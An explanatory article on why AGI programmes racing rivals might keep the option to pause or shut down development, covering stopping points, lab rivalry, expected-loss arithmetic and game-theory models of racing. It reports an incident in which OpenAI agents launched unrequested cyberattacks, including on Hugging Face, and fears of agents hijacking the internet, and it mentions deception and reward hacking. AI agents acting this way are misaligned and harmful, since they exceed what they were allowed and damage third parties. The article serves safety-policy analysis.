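# Pause and Shutdown Provisions in AGI Development Programmes under Competitive Pressure

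## What is a pause option in an AGI programme?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at essentially all intellectual work. An AGI programme is a company's or state's organised effort to build it. A programme has a pause option if its leaders keep the ability to pause, slow down or abandon development, whether or not they ever use it. Most of the difficulties with the option arise because leaders who stop have, by default, no say over rivals who carry on.

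### Companies and a possible state programme

Companies run the AGI programmes that are now competing. The main ones in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell access to their current models while they build the next. None of them has reached AGI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the strongest from Anthropic and OpenAI, real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

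A state-run AGI programme is so far only a proposal. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get to AGI first. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks which safeguards would be needed if the US government put AGI development into a single project under its direct control. She takes no position on whether centralisation is likely or wise.

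A company programme and a national project differ in who can decide to stop and in which competitors remain. A company's executives answer to a board and to investors, and some of their strongest competitors work in the same country. In Hastings-Woodhouse's project, a board with legal authority from Congress would approve or refuse the major steps, and one set of rules for stopping would cover the whole national effort, though foreign rivals would remain.

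### Where development can stop

A training run is the computation that produces a model. In its first part, pretraining, the model learns from very large datasets. In the second, post-training, developers shape its behaviour, for example by improving it in particular fields and adding safety features. Staff then often put the finished model to work inside the organisation before anyone outside can use it, which is called internal deployment. Release to customers comes later, if it comes at all. Leaders can stop at several points along this path:

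1. **Before pretraining.** The plans for the run are final but the computation has not begun. Stopping here means that no new model comes into existence.
2. **During pretraining.** Staff halt the computation. Hastings-Woodhouse calls the technical step uncomplicated and expects getting permission to take longer. Developers save copies of the model as a run proceeds, so they can later pick it up from the last copy. She also proposes a separate checkpoint between pretraining and post-training.
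3. **Before internal deployment.** The model exists, but staff may not use it in their work, or may use it for some purposes (safety research, say) and not for others.
4. **Before release.** Customers do not get the model. The organisation can go on using it.

Holding back a release therefore does not stop a programme, and may not even slow it, since the unreleased model can help to build its successor. Internal use is already normal. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the results of a pilot study in which METR, a research group that assesses risks from AI, examined the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's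 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

Hastings-Woodhouse lists several things that could go wrong at this stage, before any customer has used the model. A thief could steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or the developers could misuse the model. A model could also speed up AI research so much that people can no longer follow it. She would therefore add a checkpoint whenever staff want to give a model access to more systems, data or computing power.

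The last of those dangers is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable AI models. At the extreme, a model designs and trains its own successor with no human involvement. It is a matter of degree, and a company whose model writes most of its code is already some way along. A programme in this position might also want to pause the use of its models in AI research.

All of these activities use compute, the calculation that goes into training or running a model. Developers get it by buying or renting specialised chips in data centres, and researchers measure it by counting arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in early 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train.

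Compute is easier to measure than capability, but a model trained with less compute can be more capable. According to Epoch's figures, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a sixth of the compute used for GPT-4, yet the March 2025 version of V3 scores well above GPT-4 on Epoch's general index of capability (137 against 126). Better methods made up for the smaller amount of compute. A cap on the size of training runs would therefore leave some room for models to keep improving.

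### Pausing, slowing down and shutting down

A pause is a temporary halt to a stated activity, such as a training run or the internal use of a model. It covers only that activity, so leaders who announce a pause in training may keep using their existing models for research, and leaders who pause one run may continue another.

A slowdown, also called pacing, deliberately limits how fast capabilities improve without halting development. For instance, a programme could observe a fixed waiting period during which nobody may use a new model to improve later ones. Developers could also agree to limit how fast their training compute grows.

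Shutdown means switching off a running system, a training run or a whole programme, with no promise to restart. A pause can involve the same physical act but differs in what leaders have committed to do afterwards, so they need some answer to when work will resume. Work could, for example, resume once there is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a specific next step. Leaders can also decide in advance when to stop by setting a risk threshold, which is a level of capability or danger that requires a specified response.

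Pauses also differ in who stops. In a unilateral pause, one developer decides to stop on its own, while in a coordinated pause several developers stop on shared terms. An internationally agreed pause rests on a commitment between states, each of which must enforce it on the developers in its own territory. Coordinated and international pauses raise the problem of verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping the agreement. A state-run programme blurs these categories slightly. If the US government ran the only American AGI project and halted it, the halt would be unilateral at the international level but would cover every frontier developer in the country.

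### From demanding a pause to keeping the option

Public debate about pausing grew rapidly with the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published it on 22 March 2023, eight days after the release of GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly. Developers and outside experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit and oversee. The institute counts 31,810 signatures.

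In the terms above, this was a call for a coordinated pause of one activity, with states as the fallback. Nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute stressed that it did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw systems already on the market. The pause covers systems "more powerful" than GPT-4 in the letter, but models "larger" than GPT-4 in the FAQs. If size means training compute, the letter's wording would cover a model like DeepSeek's V3, but the FAQs' wording would not.

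The signatories also quoted OpenAI's statement that it might at some point be important for the most advanced efforts to limit the growth of compute for new models. Such a limit would have slowed development rather than paused it. The signatories replied that the point had come and asked for a six-month pause, which did not take place.

Two and a half years later, Hastings-Woodhouse argued that the leaders of a government AGI project should "maintain optionality", meaning that they should be ready to give up on building AGI quickly if they receive compelling evidence that they cannot do it safely. She assumes that the project would start out with the aim of reaching AGI before America's adversaries, and she agrees that keeping autocratic states from dominating the world through AI should be a key priority. She does not ask the project to stop on any particular date, and a project that followed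 her advice might never stop.

Before an organisation can choose to pause, it has to prepare, and most of that work comes long before anyone wants to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse includes in this preparation emergency procedures that would let even junior technical staff stop a training run, and plans for high-stakes diplomacy with adversaries. An organisation can also lose the option without noticing if no one has the authority to halt a run, or if evidence of danger does not reach the people with that authority.

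The wording has since spread to AI companies. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that everyone would be better off with an "option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies later signed a petition for an international framework to control the pace of development.

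### Who is racing in late 2026, and how far apart they are

A programme's lead is the time a rival would need to reach the programme's present capability. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers usually compare test scores and convert the difference into months. The most common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Epoch AI finds that the best score rises by about 14 points a year, so one point corresponds to a little under a month.

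The gaps between the top American companies are small. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 when it first took the top place, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. That gap is less than two months of progress at the average rate. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra was tied for first place with another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was level with Fable 5.1, the closest Google had come to the lead since February. By November, the top two were newer models, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

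Which company leads depends on the kind of work. In Lee's comparison, OpenAI was ahead overall and in mathematics, while Anthropic was ahead in software engineering, by 167 to 164. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, which used a different set of 206 tasks from eleven fields, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) also put GPT-6.2 Astra first and judged it weak at software engineering. A company may also be using a stronger model internally than any it has released, so rankings of released models are an imperfect guide to how far one programme is ahead of another.

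The main Chinese developers are Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Z.AI (GLM). Estimates of how far they trail American developers range from a few weeks to most of a year. Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, ranging from four to 14 months. In 2026 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro at about the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The Decoder reported that DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly equal to much newer American ones.

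In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it behind only the two most recent American models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

Open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, can be downloaded and run by anyone. According to Epoch AI, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight index points, since January 2026. At 14 points a year, eight points would be nearly seven months. The two figures differ partly because the best score rose faster than usual in early 2026, and the conversion from points to months is rough. Mantell and Stewart put the open-weight lag in cybersecurity alone at six to seven months.

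For judging how long a programme could stop before a rival caught up, the gap between the United States and China is more useful in months than as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The Chinese state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. These small percentages are compatible with a lag of months. In December 2025, DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 144.6 on Epoch's index and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0, a difference of 5%, or about six months at the usual rate of progress.

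A lead measured in months shows how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The follower will take that long to reach the leader's present position only if it keeps up the leader's past pace. In late November 2026 there were signs that the Chinese companies might not keep up that pace. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts their access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in data centres abroad. American companies have also become better at preventing distillation, the practice of training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

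Unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said that Z.AI is behind schedule on its next flagship model, and that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. A day later, Ahmed (2026) said in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could be up to nine months behind.

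## Why would a programme that wants to be first keep the option of stopping?

A programme that is a few months ahead would lose some of its lead by stopping, but one reason to keep the option is that its leaders do not know how hard alignment will be. Alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, may prove easy or extremely hard, and researchers disagree about which. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic's view that the difficulty of building safe advanced AI could lie anywhere from "very easy to impossible".

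Leaders will learn more about how difficult alignment is as they go. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that they watch how hard it is to get rid of known faults in their models, such as deception, vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by exploiting flaws in the grading). Alignment is probably on the harder side if the faults persist, and easier if the fixes keep working as models grow. Leaders can use this information only if they can still change course when they get it.

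A programme's leaders may also get only one chance to build AGI safely. Engineers usually improve a technology by building it, seeing how it fails and correcting the fault. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that this would work with systems more capable than people, since nobody could undo a loss of control over them. Leaders who stop without good reason lose time and perhaps their lead, but they can start again, whereas those who carry on when they should have stopped may never be able to correct the mistake. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) similarly argues that rejecting an alignment method that would have worked does comparatively little harm, while trusting one that fails could do an astronomical amount.

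Economists call the right to act later, after learning more, a real option. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this idea to the AGI race. In its model, time spent before deployment also lets developers learn about safety, which changes the payoff, whereas in conventional real-option models safety testing is a fixed cost that does not alter what the project is worth.

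Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, calls the same idea "building the brakes" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Some people accept that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only by holding AI development back, yet oppose any means of doing so. Carlsmith says their plan in those scenarios is "to die". He thinks the case for having the option is quite strong in principle, but he is much less sure how well it would work in practice.

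### A worked example

Suppose the leaders of a programme have to decide now whether to keep the option of stopping. The numbers below are made up for illustration and are in arbitrary units of harm.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the system is unsafe | 0.1 |
| q | Chance of detecting this in time, if it is unsafe | 0.5 |
| H | Harm of going on with an unsafe system | 1000 |
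| C | Cost of stopping when the system is unsafe | 300 |
| k | Upkeep of the option (tests, staff, procedures) | 5 |
| f | Chance of a false alarm, if the system is safe | 0.1 |
| D | Cost of a false alarm | 50 |

D is smaller than C because staff can look into a false alarm and resume work, while a real fault may take a long time to fix.

Without the option, the leaders go ahead whatever happens, and their expected loss is pH, or 100. With the option, they always pay the upkeep. If the system is unsafe, they may find out in time and pay C instead of H. If it is safe, they may stop for nothing and pay D. The expected loss is then

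k + p[qC + (1 − q)H] + (1 − p)fD = 5 + 65 + 4.5 = 74.5

The option pays if this is less than pH, which simplifies to

pq(H − C) > k + (1 − p)fD

Here the left side is 35 and the right side is 9.5, so the option is well worth keeping. It would still be worth keeping if the leaders put the chance of an unsafe system at only 3%, so even leaders who are fairly confident in their own work have good reason to keep it.

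A programme should expect most alarms to be false. The chance that the system is unsafe and the alarm sounds is 0.05 (p times q), and the chance that it is safe and the alarm sounds is 0.09, so only about 36% of alarms are real. Stopping is still the right response to an alarm, because it has an expected loss of about 139, compared with about 357 for going on. A board that has seen one or two false alarms may find this hard to accept, and the option of stopping is worth nothing if the board no longer stops when an alarm sounds.

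The result also depends on q, the chance of timely detection. With the other numbers unchanged, the option is no longer worth keeping once q falls below about 14%. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives some reason to doubt detection. In its mathematical model, catastrophic outcomes remain possible under a wide class of alignment tests, even when researchers can enforce strong guarantees, but the paper does not establish how likely those outcomes are.

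C can change the answer too. If it rises from 300 to 900, the left side falls to 5 and the option is no longer worth keeping. The break-even value of C is 810. C includes what the programme loses to rivals and any harm those rivals go on to cause, so leaders who expect a careless competitor to continue even if they stop should use a high value for C.

### Benefits that arrive later

Any pause delays whatever good AGI would do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to draw attention to the dangers of AI far more capable than people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he now compares building such an AI to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", because everyone alive today will die without it and it might save many of them. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting if we count only people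 who already exist.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has a personal reason to share this concern. He recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

In Bostrom's timing model, the best plan under many settings is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026). A programme can follow that plan only if it can stop at the right moment, probably when a finished and very valuable model is already running on its own computers. Bostrom also warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good, which is a reason to prepare for one properly.

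As Bostrom noted when he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, the calculation leaves out the impersonal point of view, from which the main aim is to keep humanity from being destroyed. Other models give very different answers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for the economic growth that AI could bring. The limit is 0.28% for a single risk at the moment AI takes over. If the risk continues and grows as people get richer, the planner would never accept it. Much of the dispute over delay is about assumptions like these.

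A delay can also lead to deaths by leaving people exposed for longer to other threats to humanity, such as engineered pathogens, that a safe superintelligence could reduce. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) proposes that delay tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of all the others, and to raise it if the risk from AI is relatively low.

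All these costs belong in C and D. They make stopping more expensive, so leaders should not stop for a trivial reason. But a programme incurs them only if it uses the option. If it never has cause to stop, its only cost is that of maintaining the option.

### An authoritarian state gets there first

If a democratic country's programme stops, an authoritarian government might build AGI first and use it to dominate others. Supporters of restraint, including Hastings-Woodhouse, take this risk seriously. Carlsmith lists ceding ground to authoritarian regimes as one way restraint could do more harm than good.

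Hastings-Woodhouse replies that uncontrolled AI would be extremely dangerous whichever country built it. Being first protects a country from its rival only if the country can control what it has built. If it cannot, continuing adds another danger, and its leaders would do better to pursue diplomacy or slow the rival down.

The last of these is part of Amodei's proposal. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them, and to act against smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that there are other ways to hold China back and that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. However, China's government reacted with hostility, as the title of Stan's article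 indicates. Export controls may give an American programme more time in which to stop, but they may also make China less willing to agree to stop.

The objection is stronger the longer the programme stops. Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead", where the leader uses up its head start doing safety work without falling behind, from dropping out of the race. A programme with a lead of several months could stop for some weeks and still be ahead, but if it stopped for several years, it would almost certainly fall behind. The fear of an authoritarian victory is therefore a strong argument against a long unilateral halt, but a much weaker one against keeping the option of a short one.

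### What to do with the extra time

Developers could also stop, learn nothing and resume in the same position as before. Amodei gives this as his reason for rejecting the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause, which he says "made little sense". The models of that time could not act coherently on their own in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems would, he says, have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

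Two developments changed Amodei's mind in 2026. The first, he writes, is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models now help build their successors. The second was an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including on the company Hugging Face. He worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

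Amodei also believes that developers could now use extra time well. Current models can already misbehave in ways that matter, so researchers can study the problem directly. He calls these models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Some of the work would go into interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model. In another essay, he compares the goal of interpretability to a precise MRI scan and writes that the research is behind AI as a whole. He would also like the public to have more time to decide how society should use the technology.

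All of this assumes that safety research is productive, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of it provides. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds a model around this unknown. In it, a catastrophic loss of control can come from two sources. One is running the present model, which adds some danger every month. The other is the step to a stronger model. A pause in development removes the second danger while it lasts but leaves the first. Meanwhile, safety research produces knowledge that reduces the danger at every later stage. The value of pausing for one more month is

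mA − w

where m is the protection that a month of research adds, A is all the danger that still lies ahead, and w is the danger of running the present model for a month. If research achieves nothing, m is zero and the pause only adds exposure.

Gan bases his numbers on a scenario from the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and policy proposals on AI. The scenario begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering. At full speed, developers need 18 months to go from this to an AI that surpasses top experts at virtually all cognitive work, and the chance of catastrophe along the way is 75%. At the start of this period, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so a month's pause is worth 0.117, about a twelfth of the danger ahead. If the developer pauses for a year at this point and moves its capability research compute to safety, the chance of catastrophe falls to 15%.

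These figures show what follows from the group's judgements and are not forecasts. The 75% in particular is high compared with the medians of 5 to 10% that Gan reports from surveys of AI researchers.

In the same scenario, with the usual amount of safety research, pausing does more harm than good from about month 16 of the 18. By then the current model is itself dangerous, and little development remains to benefit from what researchers learn during the pause. This holds only if the current model stays in use while development is paused. Leaders who also shut it down would avoid that danger, but their researchers could no longer study it in operation.

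A year may also be too short. Suppose a government caps the danger at about 1.6% per company per month and allows no stage of development to slip by more than a year. Without any safety research, the danger from the final model in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times the cap. Researchers would have to halve it nearly six times to meet the cap. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with all compute devoted to safety, so they need at least 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, they need more than 34 months, and no schedule can meet both limits. Amodei's "year or two" could be enough or far too little, and leaders would probably find out which only after the pause had begun.

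They must also choose when to use the time. In *Against SURA*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) thinks that if nobody can stop the race, careful companies should save their lead until the last possible moment, when they can do alignment research with AIs on the brink of superintelligence. Gan's results support waiting only under certain conditions. If safety research is equally productive throughout, the best time for a year-long pause is at the start. Waiting until about month nine is better if stronger models make the research three times as productive and half of what researchers learn early loses its value later. Even then, the later pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by only slightly more, 48 percentage points instead of 45.

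### A jump when the pause ends

During a pause, factories keep making chips and researchers keep having ideas. People in the field call this unused stock an overhang. When development resumes, a programme could use all of it at once and suddenly make up the lost time. McAleese lists a hardware overhang among the factors that could increase the risk from AI, and Carlsmith worries that a society could suffer if it had not adapted to the accumulated progress.

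A programme can avoid the jump in compute by limiting how much it uses when it restarts. Gan assumes that a developer's compute doubles every six months, so after a year it has four times as much. It could then follow its original path exactly one year late, using an eighth of its compute for development instead of half. The rest would be free for safety research or customers, and would speed up development only if the leaders used it for that purpose.

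After a year without progress, a developer would be under strong pressure to restart quickly. Investors and executives would want to catch up, and rivals might be close behind or already ahead. Leaders therefore need to settle in advance how fast to restart, as well as when. In a related simulation by Gan, the chance of catastrophe is 20% when the developer returns to its usual research share after a year's pause, compared with 15% when it restarts more slowly. Part of the difference arises because the pause in the 20% case also starts six weeks later.

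Ideas are harder to limit. Gan's comparison leaves out that safety research can also improve capabilities, and in it a paused developer does no capability research. If a real programme halted only its largest training run, its researchers could keep testing better methods on small models and have improvements ready for the next large run. To prevent this, leaders would have to pause some of the research too, which is harder to define and check than halting a training run.

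### Who holds the power to stop

A person who can stop an AGI programme, or an industry, can use that power for other ends. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Amodei called for a slowdown when the company he runs was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

Companies could gain from a slowdown in several ways. According to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), a slowdown could delay stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up. A "safety pause" could also give companies a convenient public explanation if progress had stalled for other reasons. These possible benefits don't prove bad faith, but they give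 outsiders reason to ask for evidence when a company says everyone should slow down.

Carlsmith is most concerned about international restraint, which tends to concentrate power and centralise AI development because someone has to enforce compliance. A company that halts its own training run does not thereby halt anyone else's, and he thinks the concern applies with less force when a single developer restrains itself.

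Giving up the power to stop would not remove power from the people at the top, since they would still be the ones who decide to go ahead. The more useful remedy is to divide the power and have others check how its holders use it. Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, takes a similar view of governments in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He expects disputed judgements and "many huge problems" if a government can block the training or use of a model, but he still prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work in the public interest.

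### Pause now, slow down or carry on

Amodei wants developers to slow down but not to stop. His plan starts with outside evaluators inside companies, moves to limits agreed between companies in democracies, and ends with coordination between states. In November, he repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. These reasons bear more on whether a halt is desirable than on whether it is feasible. He added, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Even on his view, Anthropic would therefore need a working pause option and some way of recognising that his third reason no longer held.

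Amodei's critics attack that third reason most. He writes that with the right choices people can make the risks of AI "very small". Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz grants that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence.

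Lifland disagrees about how much time is needed. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that it is serious about an agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want the United States to resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

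The mathematician Olle Häggström also wants a halt. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) returns to his image of a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, who slows from 90 km/h to 50 when he ought to stop. Anthropic had just promised not to use each new frontier model for capability research during its first 14 days, and Häggström concluded that 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50. The image fits a danger whose position nobody knows, but it leaves out competing developers, who are central to Amodei's case for continuing.

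Alexander shares the goal of a global pause and hopes it could last for decades, but he opposes the view that every careful company has a duty to stop even if the others don't. He would keep the option of stopping but not use it early. Companies that stopped alone would give up the lead they need if a global pause proved impossible, and he thinks this would improve the chance of getting one by a tiny amount at most.

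Others reject any slowdown. EconoTimes reports that President Trump did so in September for fear of losing ground to China, although Amodei notes that a later White House accord supported outside evaluators inside AI companies. In the worked example, someone with this fear would set C very high. If stopping would hand AGI to a hostile rival, C could exceed 810, and the option to stop would not be worth maintaining.

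## How do rivals change what a pause costs?

What a programme loses by pausing depends mostly on what rivals do in the meantime. If they pause too, AGI arrives later but no programme loses its position. If they carry on, the programme that paused loses some or all of its lead, and the world still faces whatever danger the rivals' systems bring. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His remark leaves open what the United States would want to do if it knew that China would pause.

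### Two games that look alike

Game theorists describe such a situation with a payoff table, which lists what each player gets from every combination of choices. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the payoff table of a prisoner's dilemma to set out the view they oppose, that powerful countries should race. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B races |
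|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by pausing. Promises to pause don't help, because a player who believes the other's promise still prefers to race. The players need something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing.

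*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) instead presents the race to superintelligence as an assurance game, which it calls a trust dilemma. Its payoffs are:

| Assurance game | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A prefers to pause if B pauses (10 against 2) and to race if B races (1 against 0). Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. A credible promise to pause if the other player does can be enough to move the players from the bad outcome, mutual racing, to the good one, mutual pausing.

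Bessent's argument holds in both games, since racing is the best reply to a rival who races. The games differ only in the best reply to a rival who pauses, which is to race in a prisoner's dilemma and to pause in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a programme has little use for the ability to stop unless it has a lead it can give up or an enforceable agreement. In an assurance game, a visible ability to stop is valuable even without these, because nobody will believe a conditional offer to pause from a programme that cannot stop.

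An assurance game, in which each side prefers to pause if the other does, can still end in a race. Suppose A thinks B will pause with probability p. Pausing is worth 10 to A if B also pauses and 0 if B races, so its expected value is 10p. Racing is worth 2 if B pauses and 1 if B races, so its expected value is 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. A should therefore pause if p is above 1/9. If pausing together were worth only 3, p would have to be above 1/2. Two governments that both want to stop might then race because each thinks the other is only 40% likely to pause.

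### How bad a catastrophe has to be

Which game the rivals are in depends on how they compare a catastrophe with losing. Suppose that a safe win is worth 1 to a state, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C. Whoever races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe, while two states that pause both develop safely later and have equal chances of winning. A state that races against a paused rival always gets there first. A's payoffs are then:

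| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| **A races** | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If B races, A should race too, because B's system creates the danger whatever A does. If B pauses, A gains by racing only if C is below about 2.3. The states are in a prisoner's dilemma below that value and an assurance game above it. For someone who thinks human extinction would be ten times as bad as a rival's victory would be good, this is clearly an assurance game. If the risk were 1%, however, C would have to exceed 49 for that to be true. Much of the disagreement about which game the states are in is disagreement about the size of the risk.

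The figure of 15% comes from Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, who build a fuller model of two states deciding whether to halt work on superintelligence. They find four possible situations:

- **Safe harmony.** The catastrophe would be so costly that both states pause.
- **Preemption.** Each fears the other's victory more than the catastrophe, and racing is the only stable outcome.
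- **Trust.** Both would rather pause together than race together, but each is afraid of pausing alone. This is the assurance game.
- **Subversion.** The leader pauses, and the state behind it uses the chance to overtake.

Preemption is most likely when the two rivals are nearly level. A smaller prize for winning makes a joint pause easier to sustain. In the table above, if the loser still got 0.3 because the winner's technology spread, the break-even value of C would fall from 2.3 to 1.3. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a stable halt are limited now but improving, as more people come to see loss of control as a serious danger. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a halt.

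Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question how much the winner of a race would gain. The case for racing assumes that whoever first controls AGI can dominate everyone else, which they doubt. They object to treating the rival's choice as fixed, since a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race.

### Racing to the precipice

A developer can also keep going and take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard model of this choice. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is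 the winner's own safety level.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care which team succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

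s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 1, safety is one half, and so is the chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's |
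|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams make disaster more likely in every column, and less enmity makes it less likely. But extra teams can lower the risk if capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat a large field. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk of disaster is 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two.

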